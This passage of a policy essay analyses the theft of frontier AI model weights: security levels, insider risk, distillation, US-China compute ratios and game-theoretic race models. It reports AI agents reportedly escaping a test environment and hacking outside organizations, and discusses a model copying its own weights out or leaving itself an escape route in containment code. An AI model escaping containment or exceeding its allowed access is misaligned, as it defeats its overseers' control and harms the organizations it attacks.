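The US government isn't well prepared to help them either. In July, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept up with Chinese efforts to steal technology, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, partly blamed the shift of resources after 2001 from tracking Chinese spies to counterterrorism. The White House has told security agencies to help protect advanced AI, but it has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework for AI like the one it has for quantum research. If RAND is right that no company can reach SL5 alone, the government's delay matters as much as what the companies do.

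### What better security would cost

Any price for SL5 would be a guess, since companies can't yet buy all of the equipment. It is easier to describe the extra staff it would require and how it would slow work down.

Some experts RAND interviewed insisted that only a few dozen people at most should have access to the weights. Others thought this unnecessary or unrealistic. A smaller group is less likely to include a spy. Dean assumes that about 0.5 percent of the employees who know a leading American company's secrets are leaking them to China, roughly the share of spies among the 1,000 most important people on the Manhattan Project. At that rate, a random group of 200 employees has a 63 percent chance of including at least one spy, and a group of 20 has a 10 percent chance.

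Careful selection of researchers would help, but perhaps not much. Ten participants in a security workshop put the chance of at least one spy or coerced person among 200 top researchers on a US government project at 51 percent, even if the government tried to keep such people out. They put the chance for a similar Chinese project at 32 percent. In Dean's forecast, the leading American company cuts the number of people who know its latest secrets from 2,000 at the end of 2026 to 100 a year later. It can do this because AI has taken over much of the research. A company that did the same today would lose the help of most of its scientists.

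Those who kept their access would also work more slowly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the top two levels of protection for ideas to require isolated buildings, government-style vetting, and limits on where researchers may travel and whom they may talk to. Protecting weights is less disruptive because researchers can use a model through software that doesn't let them copy it.

Another option is to restrict access by nationality. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, citing an undisclosed security concern. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, according to a letter from the Office of Sen. Schiff (2026). A permanent rule like this could drive away excellent researchers, and it would not stop American spies such as Theodore Hall.

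At a workshop in November 2024, 17 of 27 participants agreed that no AI company would reach SL5 for its weights unless the law required or strongly encouraged it and the government helped. Fifteen of them doubted that a government could bring an entire frontier project to SL5 in under six months, even if it made AI security its top defense priority and budgeted more than $100 billion. People who attend AI security workshops may be more worried than most. Dean, who reports these polls, allows 12 months to get from SL3 to SL5. If that is about right, a government that waits for a theft before it acts will need longer to build defenses than the length of the present American lead.

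### Known leaks and known copying

Public evidence of stolen frontier weights is scarce. RAND found one case, or arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites a Meta language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Both leaks are publicly known because the models turned up online. A government that stole a model to gain an advantage would keep its copy secret.

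Distillation is much better documented. In an April 2026 memo, the White House's science office warned that foreign groups, mostly in China, were running deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill American models through proxy accounts, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). In July, the office's director, Michael Kratsios, said the government had evidence that Moonshot had improperly used American models to build Kimi K3. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. China denied that its developers had used distillation unfairly and threatened to retaliate against any penalties. The NSA, CISA and the FBI made the accusation more formal in a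 September advisory, which Townsend describes in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026).

These distillation campaigns are not evidence that China has stolen weights. A distiller queries the model as a customer would, though this breaks the terms of service, and the developer can see the queries in its own records. Someone who copies the weights tries to leave no record, so we should expect to know much more about distillation than about weight theft, even if both were common.

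The lack of reports of a state stealing frontier weights offers little reassurance. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said the public never learned about the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of. Even the victim's government may not find out quickly. The ten workshop participants gave the US government a 47 percent chance of discovering a theft of frontier weights within a month. Oscar Seborer's espionage at Los Alamos stayed hidden for 70 years.

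Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a foreign state has already copied a frontier model. If the public had a 20 percent chance of hearing about such a theft, hearing nothing should lower that estimate to about 26 percent. These numbers are invented, but with any similar ones, hearing nothing should hardly change the estimate.

The distillation campaigns are somewhat better evidence. If Alibaba had Claude's weights, it would have had little reason to send Claude millions of messages. China's released models are also still months behind the latest American ones, which would be odd if its companies had been working from those models' weights. So Chinese companies probably don't have them. China's intelligence services might, because they could keep a stolen model for their own use, and models that nobody has released would be the hardest to trace.

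In the November 2024 poll, 21 of 27 specialists agreed that a state would most likely steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030.

### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

The security levels date from 2024, when an attacker's strength depended mostly on how many skilled people it could hire. AI is changing that. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to have no internet access, but they reportedly escaped their test environment by exploiting a previously unknown security flaw, according to a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026). Anthropic announced that its test models had also hacked other organizations, and Meta and Google say they have seen similar behavior, Alper reports.

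Outsiders still don't know everything about these incidents. Representative Greg Casar and dozens of other members of Congress asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details in August. Both companies replied, but neither gave as much information as the members requested, according to Casar's office in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). OpenAI says it investigated extensively, published a detailed report and is strengthening its security, according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*.

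The incidents show that a leading company could wrongly believe it had cut a system off from the internet. They don't show that anyone could have taken the weights, since a company doesn't keep its most closely guarded files in a test environment. They also show that AI can find and use unknown flaws, which is expensive work for human hackers. If a criminal group can rent or download that ability, it can do things that used to take a state agency. A system that met SL3 in 2024 might no longer stop the criminals that SL3 was meant to stop.

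A company's model could also steal its own weights. Dean asked workshop participants how good at hacking an AI would have to be to copy itself out of an SL4 data center. On average, they said it would have to solve problems that take a top team of five people about 300 days. Present models are probably well short of that. But in Dean's forecast for the end of 2027, AI is far better than people at hacking, and the leading American model would have a 30 percent chance of copying itself out even under SL5 protection. By then AI might be writing most of the code meant to contain it, and could leave itself a way out.

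Defenders can use the same abilities, and the leader gets them first. AISI's July study put open-weight models four to seven months behind in hacking. During those months, an American company could use its newest model to find flaws in its own systems before Chinese hackers had a model that could find them. The company has the source code and can fix what it finds, while an attacker usually has to work from outside. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that large resources on both sides favor the defender, and this applies here because a company that has found nearly all of its flaws leaves few for attackers to find.

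But AI helps most with securing software. It can review a million lines of code quickly, but it can't rebuild a data center or replace an untrustworthy chip supplier at that speed. It may help catch spies by monitoring employees, and if it takes over more of the research, fewer employees will need access. More of the secrets will then pass through AI systems, which the company also has to be able to trust. Every new model and product brings new code with new flaws, and companies racing each other will be tempted to release it before checking it properly.

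Dean tentatively expects the balance to shift in defenders' favor around 2028, once AI systems are constantly finding and repairing flaws. That seems plausible, since a fixed piece of software has a finite number of flaws and defenders can keep removing them. Until then, attackers probably gain more from better hacking models, because they can use one the day they get it, while defenders still have years of building and vetting ahead of them. In *AI 2027*, China steals the leading model early in 2027, and the American company reaches SL5 at the end of the year.

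## What stolen weights would give the thief

A thief who steals model weights still needs chips to run them, so the thief's computing power mostly determines how much of the owner's lead disappears and for how long.

### Running the model

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) imagines a leading American company, OpenBrain, that uses 6 percent of its computing power to run 250,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, and another 25 percent for experiments. A thief with a tenth of OpenBrain's computing power could run 25,000 copies with the same share. Running all 250,000 would take 60 percent of the thief's computing power, leaving much less for experiments and for training the next model.

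The thief's engineers would also have to get the model working on the chips they have. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain runs its models on the newest American chips, while China relies on a mix of domestic, older American and smuggled chips. The engineers would need software that lets the model use tools, and the knowledge to train it further. China has engineers who could do this. According to 80,000 Hours, more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees there, and more and more of them stay. A country without a serious AI project would gain less. In *AI 2027*, Russian spies routinely steal American algorithmic secrets, but Russia can't do much with them.

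A thief short of chips could train a smaller model to imitate the stolen one, then run more copies of it. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini is probably several times smaller than GPT-5, yet people comparing the two preferred GPT-5 only about 56 percent of the time, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The thief's copies would still be less capable than the original, because small models often do worse at tasks that require a lot of knowledge.

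Some dangerous uses need few chips. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the US government believes that terrorists who got the weights of Agent-3-mini, a cheaper version of Agent-3, would have a significant chance of destroying civilization. A hacker who finds a single flaw can also use it against many targets. A shortage of chips therefore limits what a thief can discover and build much more than it limits the harm the thief can do.

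### Who has the chips

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year. They didn't, but the report mainly argued that the United States would keep an advantage even if they did, because it owned far more chips, and better ones. The same argument applies if China catches up by stealing an American model.

Estimates of the American advantage vary widely. Anthropic cites an unnamed study that puts it at about 11 to 1 if the United States tightens its export controls. Anthropic's comparison of Huawei's output with Nvidia's appears to come from the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. That analysis favors Huawei by assuming it made 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate. But it compares only the two companies' production, so it leaves out China's use of American chips, which 80,000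 Hours expects to provide about two-thirds of the country's AI computing power by the end of 2027.

80,000 Hours gives a ratio of 16 to 1. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), an overview on an investment site, attributes this figure to the Institute for Progress and describes it as an advantage in training compute, which is only part of a country's computing power. The Institute for Progress has published higher ratios for chips made in 2026 alone. Among the lower estimates, *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts chips without adjusting for quality, and *Why America Wins*, from the AI Futures Project, compares the two countries' shares of advanced chips in 2024.

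| Source | What it compares | US to China |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | number of AI chips, end of 2025 | about 3 to 1 |
| AI Futures Project | advanced AI chips, 2024 | about 5 to 1 |
| Epoch AI | AI computing power acquired since 2022 | about 7 to 1 |
| Study cited by Anthropic | computing power if export controls tighten | about 11 to 1 |
| 80,000 Hours | AI computing power, late 2026 | about 16 to 1 |
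| Institute for Progress | chips made in 2026, with no exports to China and no smuggling | between 21 to 1 and 49 to 1 |

Epoch AI's estimate from customs records is probably the best guide to the computing power a thief could use today. By that estimate, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself. But customs records may miss smuggled chips. Epoch AI thinks smugglers had moved the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, or about 3 percent of the world's stock.

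Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, but their government would probably not run a stolen AGI in a foreign data center, where the operator or American intelligence might discover it. Data centers in China that use Chinese chips are much smaller than the largest American ones. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI.

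Washington could quickly change the ratio of American to Chinese computing power. The Institute for Progress estimated that the United States would get 31 times as much new computing power as China in 2026 if it banned all exports of AI chips to China and nobody smuggled any. If it allowed sales of one Nvidia chip, the B30A, the advantage would fall to less than 4 times. Export rules therefore affect how much China could gain from a theft and how fast it can progress without one.

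A country's share of the world's chips can also overstate the advantage of the company that loses its model. In *AI 2027*, American companies have 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and China has 10 percent, but OpenBrain, whose model China steals, has only 20 percent. China gives almost all of its chips to one developer, DeepCent, so OpenBrain has twice as much computing power as DeepCent. The White House considers taking other companies' data centers and giving them to OpenBrain, which would raise its advantage to five to one.

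In practice, China's AI companies do not pool their chips like this. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI. But a government that had just stolen an AGI would have a strong reason to pool its country's chips.

### How long it takes to regain the lead

Suppose a theft leaves the thief *d* months behind, and the thief then advances at a fraction *r* of the leader's pace. After *t* months, the leader is ahead by

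*d* + (1 − *r*)*t* months.

In this example, the leader is 7 months ahead before the theft, which is the average gap between American and Chinese models that Epoch AI has measured since 2023. The other numbers are invented, and the example is not a forecast. The theft leaves the thief 2 months behind (*d* = 2), and the thief then advances at half the leader's pace (*r* = 0.5). The lead grows by half a month every month, so the leader needs 10 months to regain the 5 it lost.

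If the thief steals the newest model every 6 months and is 2 months behind after each theft, the lead grows from 2 months to 5 between thefts but gets no larger, however long the race lasts.

The result depends heavily on the thief's pace:

| Thief's pace compared with the leader's | Months to regain a 7-month lead | Longest lead if there is a theft every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 6.7 | 6.5 months |
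| 50 percent | 10 | 5 months |
| 75 percent | 20 | 3.5 months |
| 90 percent | 50 | 2.6 months |

Like most published estimates, these gaps are "backward-looking", a term scaling01 uses in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. A thief moving at half the leader's pace needs 4 months to cover a 2-month gap, and the leader has advanced further by then. The leader therefore has somewhat more time than the formula suggests, even after a theft that leaves a short gap.

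Chinese models have neither caught up with American ones nor fallen far behind since 2023, so Chinese developers have advanced about as fast as American ones. If they could maintain that pace after a theft left them 2 months behind, the United States would never regain its old lead. But they have kept up partly by copying models and ideas that American companies had already released. A thief with an unreleased model might be ahead of everything on the market, so it would have little left to copy and would have to rely on its own chips and researchers. As the gap widened again, it would have more to copy and could speed up. The American lead would therefore probably grow quickly at first and then level off near its old size, rather than grow forever, as the formula implies.

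### Compared with distillation and stolen secrets

Epoch AI asked in April 2026 whether developers with a tenth of the frontier companies' computing power could keep up by copying. It concluded that distillation helps them most, and that they may get close to a frontier model's general ability with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less.

The evidence for this is thin. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much data. Its developers combined distillation with other methods, so distillation can explain at most a sixfold saving. Distillation also needs little data from the original model. About 4 billion tokens, the fragments of words that models process, are enough to distill DeepSeek's R1 model, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

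Analysts disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese companies. 80,000 Hours compares it to giving them four times as many chips. Beren (2026) agrees in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that distillation gives a model's reasoning a good start, but thinks its effect has been exaggerated and that it is far from the main cause of Chinese progress. Epoch AI's analysis partly supports Beren, since a developer that distills a model will probably still have to do a lot of its own reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error.

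The figure of four times as many chips fits the Institute for Progress's estimate that distillation halves a 13-month lead. If 16 times the computing power gives a 13-month lead and 4 times gives half that, the lead grows by a little over three months each time the ratio doubles. A country with a seventh of the leader's computing power and nothing to copy would then be about nine months behind. This crude extrapolation suggests that stopping all copying would add only a few months to America's lead unless the gap in chips also widened.

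Epoch AI thinks that copying methods helps less than distillation. The copier has to find out which ideas work and then train a new model, which may take three months while the leader moves further ahead. Still, ideas can spread quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with little public information. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several other developers followed within months. The leaders also copy good ideas from those behind them, which offsets some of the followers' gain.

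Aschenbrenner gives a much higher estimate, that secrets could be worth 10 to 100 times as much computing power by the time of AGI. Part of the disagreement is about what the follower gets. Epoch AI considers researchers who gossip, change jobs or work out a method from public information, while a spy with access to a company's code and records would also learn which experiments had failed. Not having to repeat those experiments would help a developer with few chips a great deal.

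Unlike a distiller, a thief with the weights can read all of the model's reasoning and produce as much training data as its own chips allow. But it would still need the owner's methods, or methods of its own, to make further progress once the stolen model was out of date.

### When the stolen model can do AI research

A model that can do AI research might work out the owner's methods by itself. Stealing it would then speed up the thief's progress as well as close the gap.

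It is uncertain how soon AI research could be automated. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate it fully by 2028. In a simple forecast by METR, which tests AI systems, AI does more than 99 percent of the research tasks by 2032. It isn't clear that automation so far has made AI improve faster. Anthropic's own tests suggest that progress sped up with its Mythos models, but Epoch AI's index showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. Fist and colleagues think even full automation might only keep progress going at its present rate, because computing power is limited or because further improvements become harder to find.

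Trevor Levin, who writes about AI policy, describes how a theft could alarm a country that is still well ahead. In Levin's example, Country X has a model that can do 90 percent of AI research. X has enough computing power to train a much better model in about 4 months, and that model could train something close to superintelligence in another 4. Country Y then gets the weights, and X knows it. Y has a fifth of X's computing power, so each step should take it 20 months.

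On these estimates, X needs 8 months and Y needs 40. X would win easily if it worked at full speed, but neither country knows how long the steps will take. X thinks each step could take Y anywhere from 5 to 80 months. Levin concludes that X can count on only 5 months before Y might have superintelligence. Without the theft, Y would probably have needed at least 12 months to build a model like X's, so X could have counted on 17 months. It could have spent more than half its computing power on safety and still had time to negotiate with Y.

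Levin's estimate of 5 months covers only one of the two steps. If Y has to complete both, X can count on about 10 months after a theft and 22 without one. Either way, theft shortens X's period of relative safety by 12 months. The wide range may also make X more afraid than it should be. If the research turns out to be easy for Y, it will probably be easy for X too, and X has five times as much computing power. Theft therefore reduces X's chance of winning less than it reduces X's freedom to be careful, since Y could still finish first if X spent most of its computing power on safety or stopped for a year to test its model.

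Levin accepts that theft matters less if it takes an enormous amount of computing power to get from a model that does AI research to one that could cause a global catastrophe. One reply was that the research model would quickly find ways to train AI with much less computing power, so Y's shortage of chips might not hold it back for long. Anthropic argues instead that the side with more chips will also find better methods, because finding them takes experiments, and experiments take computing power.

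The numbers in *AI 2027* mostly support Anthropic on this point. OpenBrain's first 200,000 copies of Agent-3 do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers sped up 30 times. Yet OpenBrain's research on algorithms goes only four times as fast, partly because coding is only part of it. Later models are better at choosing experiments but have to wait for chips to run them. If real AI research is like this, a thief with few chips will fall behind even if its copies are as clever as the leader's.

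A lead of a few months can be decisive if research speeds up enormously and the leader can use the results before its rival gets them. By September 2027 in the scenario, OpenBrain is making a year's worth of progress on algorithms every week. A rival two months behind is then more than eight years behind at the old pace. If the leader could use that progress to disable its rival's weapons or computers within the two months, it would win. A rival that stole the model just before the speedup could prevent this by speeding up at almost the same time, but a model stolen six months earlier might be of little help.

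The outcome depends instead on computing power if progress in methods levels off before anyone gains a decisive advantage. *AI 2027* gives the example of AI that suddenly makes research on methods 100 times as fast. The cost of training a given model might then halve 5 to 10 times in a few weeks or months before progress hits diminishing returns and physical limits. A follower would reach the same limits somewhat later, with or without a theft. Both sides would then have equally good methods, but a country with seven times the computing power could run about seven times as many copies of its AI.

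### The theft of Agent-2

In the scenario, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026. Chinese intelligence thinks it can steal the weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and improve its security. China's leaders must decide whether to steal Agent-1 now, which could make their research nearly 50 percent faster, or wait for a better model and risk being locked out.

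In the fictional scenario AI 2027, Chinese spies wait to steal Agent-2, a model that triples the pace of research on algorithms at the American company OpenBrain. In February 2027, they use an employee's access to get into about 25 servers and copy roughly 4 percent of the model from each, in less than two hours. An AI system that monitors OpenBrain's network detects the theft too late to stop it. The US president retaliates with cyberattacks on the Chinese company DeepCent, but they do little damage because China has disconnected its main data center from outside networks.

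By August, DeepCent is two months behind. AI makes its research on algorithms 10 times as fast, compared with 25 times at OpenBrain. It is progressing at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips. If it had kept that pace since February, it would be three months behind even if the theft had made the two companies equal, so it must have been faster at some point. One reason may be that the last Chinese spy was still passing on OpenBrain's secrets, including the design of Agent-3, until the US government caught the spy that summer.

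China doesn't steal the weights of Agent-3 or Agent-4. Agent-3 takes up about 10 terabytes, and OpenBrain closes many of the fast internet connections to its data centers, so another theft like the first would take more than three months. DeepCent is only two or three months behind, so by the time it finished copying the model, it could have built one at least as good. In terms of the formula, a theft helps only if *d* is smaller than the present gap.

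One of the scenario's writers later called this choice a toss-up and said it was very plausible that China would steal Agent-3 or Agent-4 too. He added that the group had assumed the two sides' attempts to sabotage each other would roughly cancel out, and that both projects could have slowed a great deal if sabotage were easier.

A reader objected that it was naive to think China could steal the weights only once or twice, especially when it could also distill models from their outputs. A reviewer who commented on the scenario before publication partly agreed, guessing that China would have stolen at least what Agent-3 or Agent-4 had learned in reinforcement learning, and probably the full weights. The reviewer said limits on outgoing data would protect less than the scenario assumes, because developers were moving towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning and thieves might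 compress what they took. The reviewer still thought China might steal weights only once, since OpenBrain builds only three main models before its security becomes very good in December 2027, and stealing two would mean stealing most of them.

The argument that China had little to gain from a second theft also depends on measuring the gap in calendar months. A two-month gap is short in February, when AI makes OpenBrain's research three times as fast. By September, two months contain more than eight years of progress at the old pace, and Chinese leaders who understood this might have accepted almost any loss or risk to get Agent-4.

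## Whether a smaller lead makes the race more dangerous

Stolen weights help the thief catch up, and most people who worry about AI assume that competitors take less care in a close race. Formal models of races partly support this assumption. But an extension of the simplest model suggests that a leader may be able to take more care if its rival expects to steal the result, because the rival then has less to fear from losing. Whether theft makes a disaster more likely depends on when the theft happens and how well the thief controls the stolen AI.

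### Two states and one finish line

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the simplest model. It allows any number of teams, but two states are enough to show how it works. Each state has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a state down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the state with the higher score builds AGI first. The winner's AGI works as intended with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for both states.

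A state's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if its rival wins safely. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity. If *e* is 0, a state doesn't care who wins. If *e* is 1, it thinks a safe win by its rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the states know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by *D*, and it chooses safety *s*. The follower can still win if its own safety is just below *s* − *D*. Its payoff is then about *s* − *D*, because that is its chance of avoiding a disaster. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. It will therefore cut corners and overtake the leader if

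*s* − *D* > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

So the safety that the leader can afford is

*s* = *D*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

The leader takes only as much risk as it needs to keep the follower from overtaking it. With an enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety of 0.5, and there is a 50 percent chance of disaster. The follower would have to cut its own safety to 0.1 to win, and winning at that risk is worth no more to it than letting the leader win.

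It isn't obvious what a lead of 0.4 means. Capability and safety are on the same scale, so *D* is the lead as a fraction of the delay that complete safety would cause. If complete safety would delay a project by 20 months, a lead of eight months is 0.4 and a lead of two months is 0.1. This table gives the chance of disaster for an enmity of 0.8:

| Delay needed for complete safety | 2-month lead | 8-month lead | 24-month lead |
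|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 months | 87.5% | 50% | 0% |
| 60 months | 96% | 83% | 50% |

The percentages are far too high to be forecasts, partly because disaster is certain in the model if the winner takes no precautions. But they show how much the value of a lead depends on how long it takes to make AGI safe. The 24-month lead at the top of Anthropic's range might be enough if Amodei is right that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but even a leader with 24 months would have to skip some safety work if Lifland is right that safety needs many years.

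Halving enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead, because only the ratio of *D* to *e* matters. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging their projects. They also find that adding teams increases the danger in this version of the model, because the best two teams are then likely to be closer together. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1 and enmity is 0.8, their formula gives an average risk of 59 percent with two teams and 79 percent with five.

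### Theft before the finish

Armstrong and colleagues don't include theft. The calculations about it below extend their model and do not come from any published paper.

Suppose the follower steals the leader's latest model during the race, and the lead falls from 0.4 to 0.1. If complete safety takes 20 months, the lead shrinks from eight months to two. If both states know about the theft, the leader still wins, but only by cutting its safety from 0.5 to 0.125, which raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 87.5 percent.

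If the leader doesn't discover the theft, it keeps its safety at 0.5 because it thinks it is still 0.4 ahead. The follower is only 0.1 behind, so it can win by setting its safety just below 0.4, and it will want to because letting the leader win is worth only 0.1 to it. The chance of disaster is then about 60 percent. In this example, a disaster is even more likely if the leader discovers the theft, because it then lowers its own safety to go faster. A real government that discovered the theft could also remove the spies or propose talks, but the model doesn't include these options.

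### Theft after the finish

Now suppose that nobody steals anything during the race, but the loser has a chance *q* of stealing the winner's AGI soon after the winner builds it. Both states then have the same AGI. Assume that this is worth 1 − *e*/2 to each, halfway between winning and losing. If the AGI is safe, the expected payoffs are:

- for the winner, (1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *e*/2) = 1 − *qe*/2
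- for the loser, (1 − *q*)(1 − *e*) + *q*(1 − *e*/2) = 1 − *e* + *qe*/2

The prospect of theft makes winning worth less and losing hurt less. The difference between them shrinks from *e* to *e*(1 − *q*), so the follower has less reason to gamble. It now overtakes the leader only if

(*s* − *D*)(1 − *qe*/2) > *s*(1 − *e* + *qe*/2).

Solving for *s* gives the safety that the leader can afford:

*s* = *D*(1 − *qe*/2) / (*e*(1 − *q*)), again up to a maximum of 1.

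With a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.8, the results are:

| Chance that the loser steals the AGI | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster in the leader's project |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 50% |
| 25% | 0.6 | 40% |
| 50% | 0.8 | 20% |
| 62.5% | 1 | 0% |

On this argument, better security could encourage racing. If a government cut the chance of its weights being stolen from 50 percent to zero, the chance of disaster in its own project would rise from 20 to 50 percent. Its rival would have more to lose by coming second and would be more willing to cut corners, so the leader would have to cut corners too.

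Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, reach a formula of the same form for AI companies that promise to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. The share that the winner gives away takes the place of the probability of theft. The companies have less to gain from winning, so they can be more careful. But the winner in their model gives away only part of the prize, while a thief also gets an AGI that it may not be able to control.

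### How much depends on the assumptions

The value that the two states place on being level matters a great deal. If it is *p* for each of them, the formula becomes

*s* = (*D*/*e*)(1 + *pq*/(1 − *q*)).

In the example above, *p* is 0.6. If both states instead think being level is as bad as losing, perhaps because they expect a long and expensive standoff, *p* is 0.2, and a 50 percent chance of theft lowers the risk of disaster only from 50 to 40 percent. If they think being level would lead to a war as bad as an AI disaster, *p* is 0 and the prospect of theft doesn't make the leader more careful. So this argument should appeal most to people who think a balance between two states with AGI would be tolerable.

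The calculation also assumes that either state could steal from the other. If the follower can steal the leader's AGI but could protect its own from theft, it has more to gain by winning. The leader can then maintain a safety level of only *D*/(*e*(1 − *q*/2)). With the same numbers, the chance of disaster rises from 20 percent to 33 percent.

Both states also have to know how likely theft is. The leader can slow down safely only if it knows the follower expects to steal its AGI and is therefore less desperate. If the leader wrongly believes its weights are secure, it will hurry as much as if they really were secure. And the theft has to happen before the winner uses its AGI to gain an advantage that a copy can't undo. If gaining that advantage takes three weeks, only the chance of a theft in those three weeks matters.

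### A careless thief

So far the stolen AGI has been as safe as the original. Let *t* be the chance that the thief runs its copy safely, given that the winner's AGI was safe. If both states choose the same level of safety as before, the chance of avoiding a disaster altogether is

*s*(1 − *q*(1 − *t*)).

With a 50 percent chance of theft and a safety of 0.8, the chance of avoiding disaster is 0.4 + 0.4*t*, where *t* is the chance that the thief runs the AGI safely. If the thief always runs it safely, the chance of avoiding disaster is 80 percent. It falls to 60 percent if *t* is 0.5, and to 50 percent if *t* is 0.25, the same as without any theft. If *t* is below 0.25, the harm from the thief therefore outweighs the benefit of the leader's extra caution.

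A thief could probably beat 25 percent if it ran the model exactly as the owner did, because it would have copied a safe system. But the thief may lack the owner's tools for monitoring the model. It may also retrain the model to be more obedient or more useful for war, which could undo some of what made the model safe.

The calculation also understates the harm from theft, because it assumes that the two states don't foresee the thief's accidents. If they do, both expect less from a safe win, since a disaster may follow anyway, so they have less to lose by cutting corners during the race. With the same numbers, the leader's safety falls from 0.8 to 0.5 + 0.3*t*, and theft makes the world safer only if *t* is above about 0.52.

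### Whether better security encourages racing

Poor security makes theft more likely both during the race and after it. Suppose a theft during the race cuts the lead to 0.1, and the loser still has a 50 percent chance of stealing the finished AGI. The leader can then maintain a safety level of only 0.2, so its project has an 80 percent chance of disaster, compared with 50 percent under perfect security throughout. The chance of a later theft would have to be 83 percent to offset the earlier theft.

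A state with poor security might get through the race without a theft, and the risk would then be 20 percent, which is lower than with perfect security. If a thief is certain to run the finished AGI safely, poor security is therefore worse on average only if the chance of a theft during the race is above 50 percent. If a thief has only an even chance of running it safely, poor security is worse on average when the chance of a theft is above 22 percent.

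For AI, the chance of an early theft is probably above 22 percent. Most of the security specialists polled in November 2024 expected a state to steal frontier weights before 2030. A theft may not cut the lead by three quarters, and nobody knows whether anyone will build AGI by then. Still, better security probably makes the race safer overall, though by less than the danger of early theft alone would suggest.

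Security could be most dangerous when it arrives late. If spies steal a model during the race and the leader then makes its finished AGI impossible to steal, the lead is 0.1 and the chance of a later theft is zero. The risk is then 87.5 percent, higher than with either perfect or poor security throughout. *AI 2027* describes roughly this case, where spies steal Agent-2 from OpenBrain in February and the company has very good security by December. Real companies may follow the same path, because they are improving their security each year but won't have time to finish if AGI comes soon.

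### When luck decides the race

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the state with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If the states' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state wins with probability

exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)).

Here exp is the exponential function, and *m* is called decisiveness. If *m* is 0, each state has an even chance of winning whatever it does. A state that scores 0.1 higher has a 62 percent chance of winning if *m* is 5, 73 percent if *m* is 10 and 99 percent if *m* is 50. As *m* rises without limit, the leader's safety approaches *D*/*e*, its value in the simpler model.

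More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Cutting corners raises a state's score, and in a decisive race even a slightly higher score makes a state much more likely to win. In a race that depends mostly on luck, cutting corners gains a state very little, so both states can be careful without losing much.

Emery-Xu and colleagues give the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much surer that they could build a bomb. The United States increased its spending until the project took 0.4 percent of GDP in 1944. It carried out the first test even though some of its physicists still worried a little that the bomb could ignite the atmosphere. But the United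 States had also entered the war in the meantime, so greater certainty can't explain all of the change.

They expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is an improved version of an existing one, and low when developers are still searching for an idea that works. If AGI turns out to be a larger version of today's models, the last part of the race could be very decisive. A theft that closed the gap at that point would be more dangerous than the same theft a few years earlier. They also warn that hype about rapid and certain progress can lead a state to wrongly think the race is decisive and cut corners for very little gain.

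### What a spy learns

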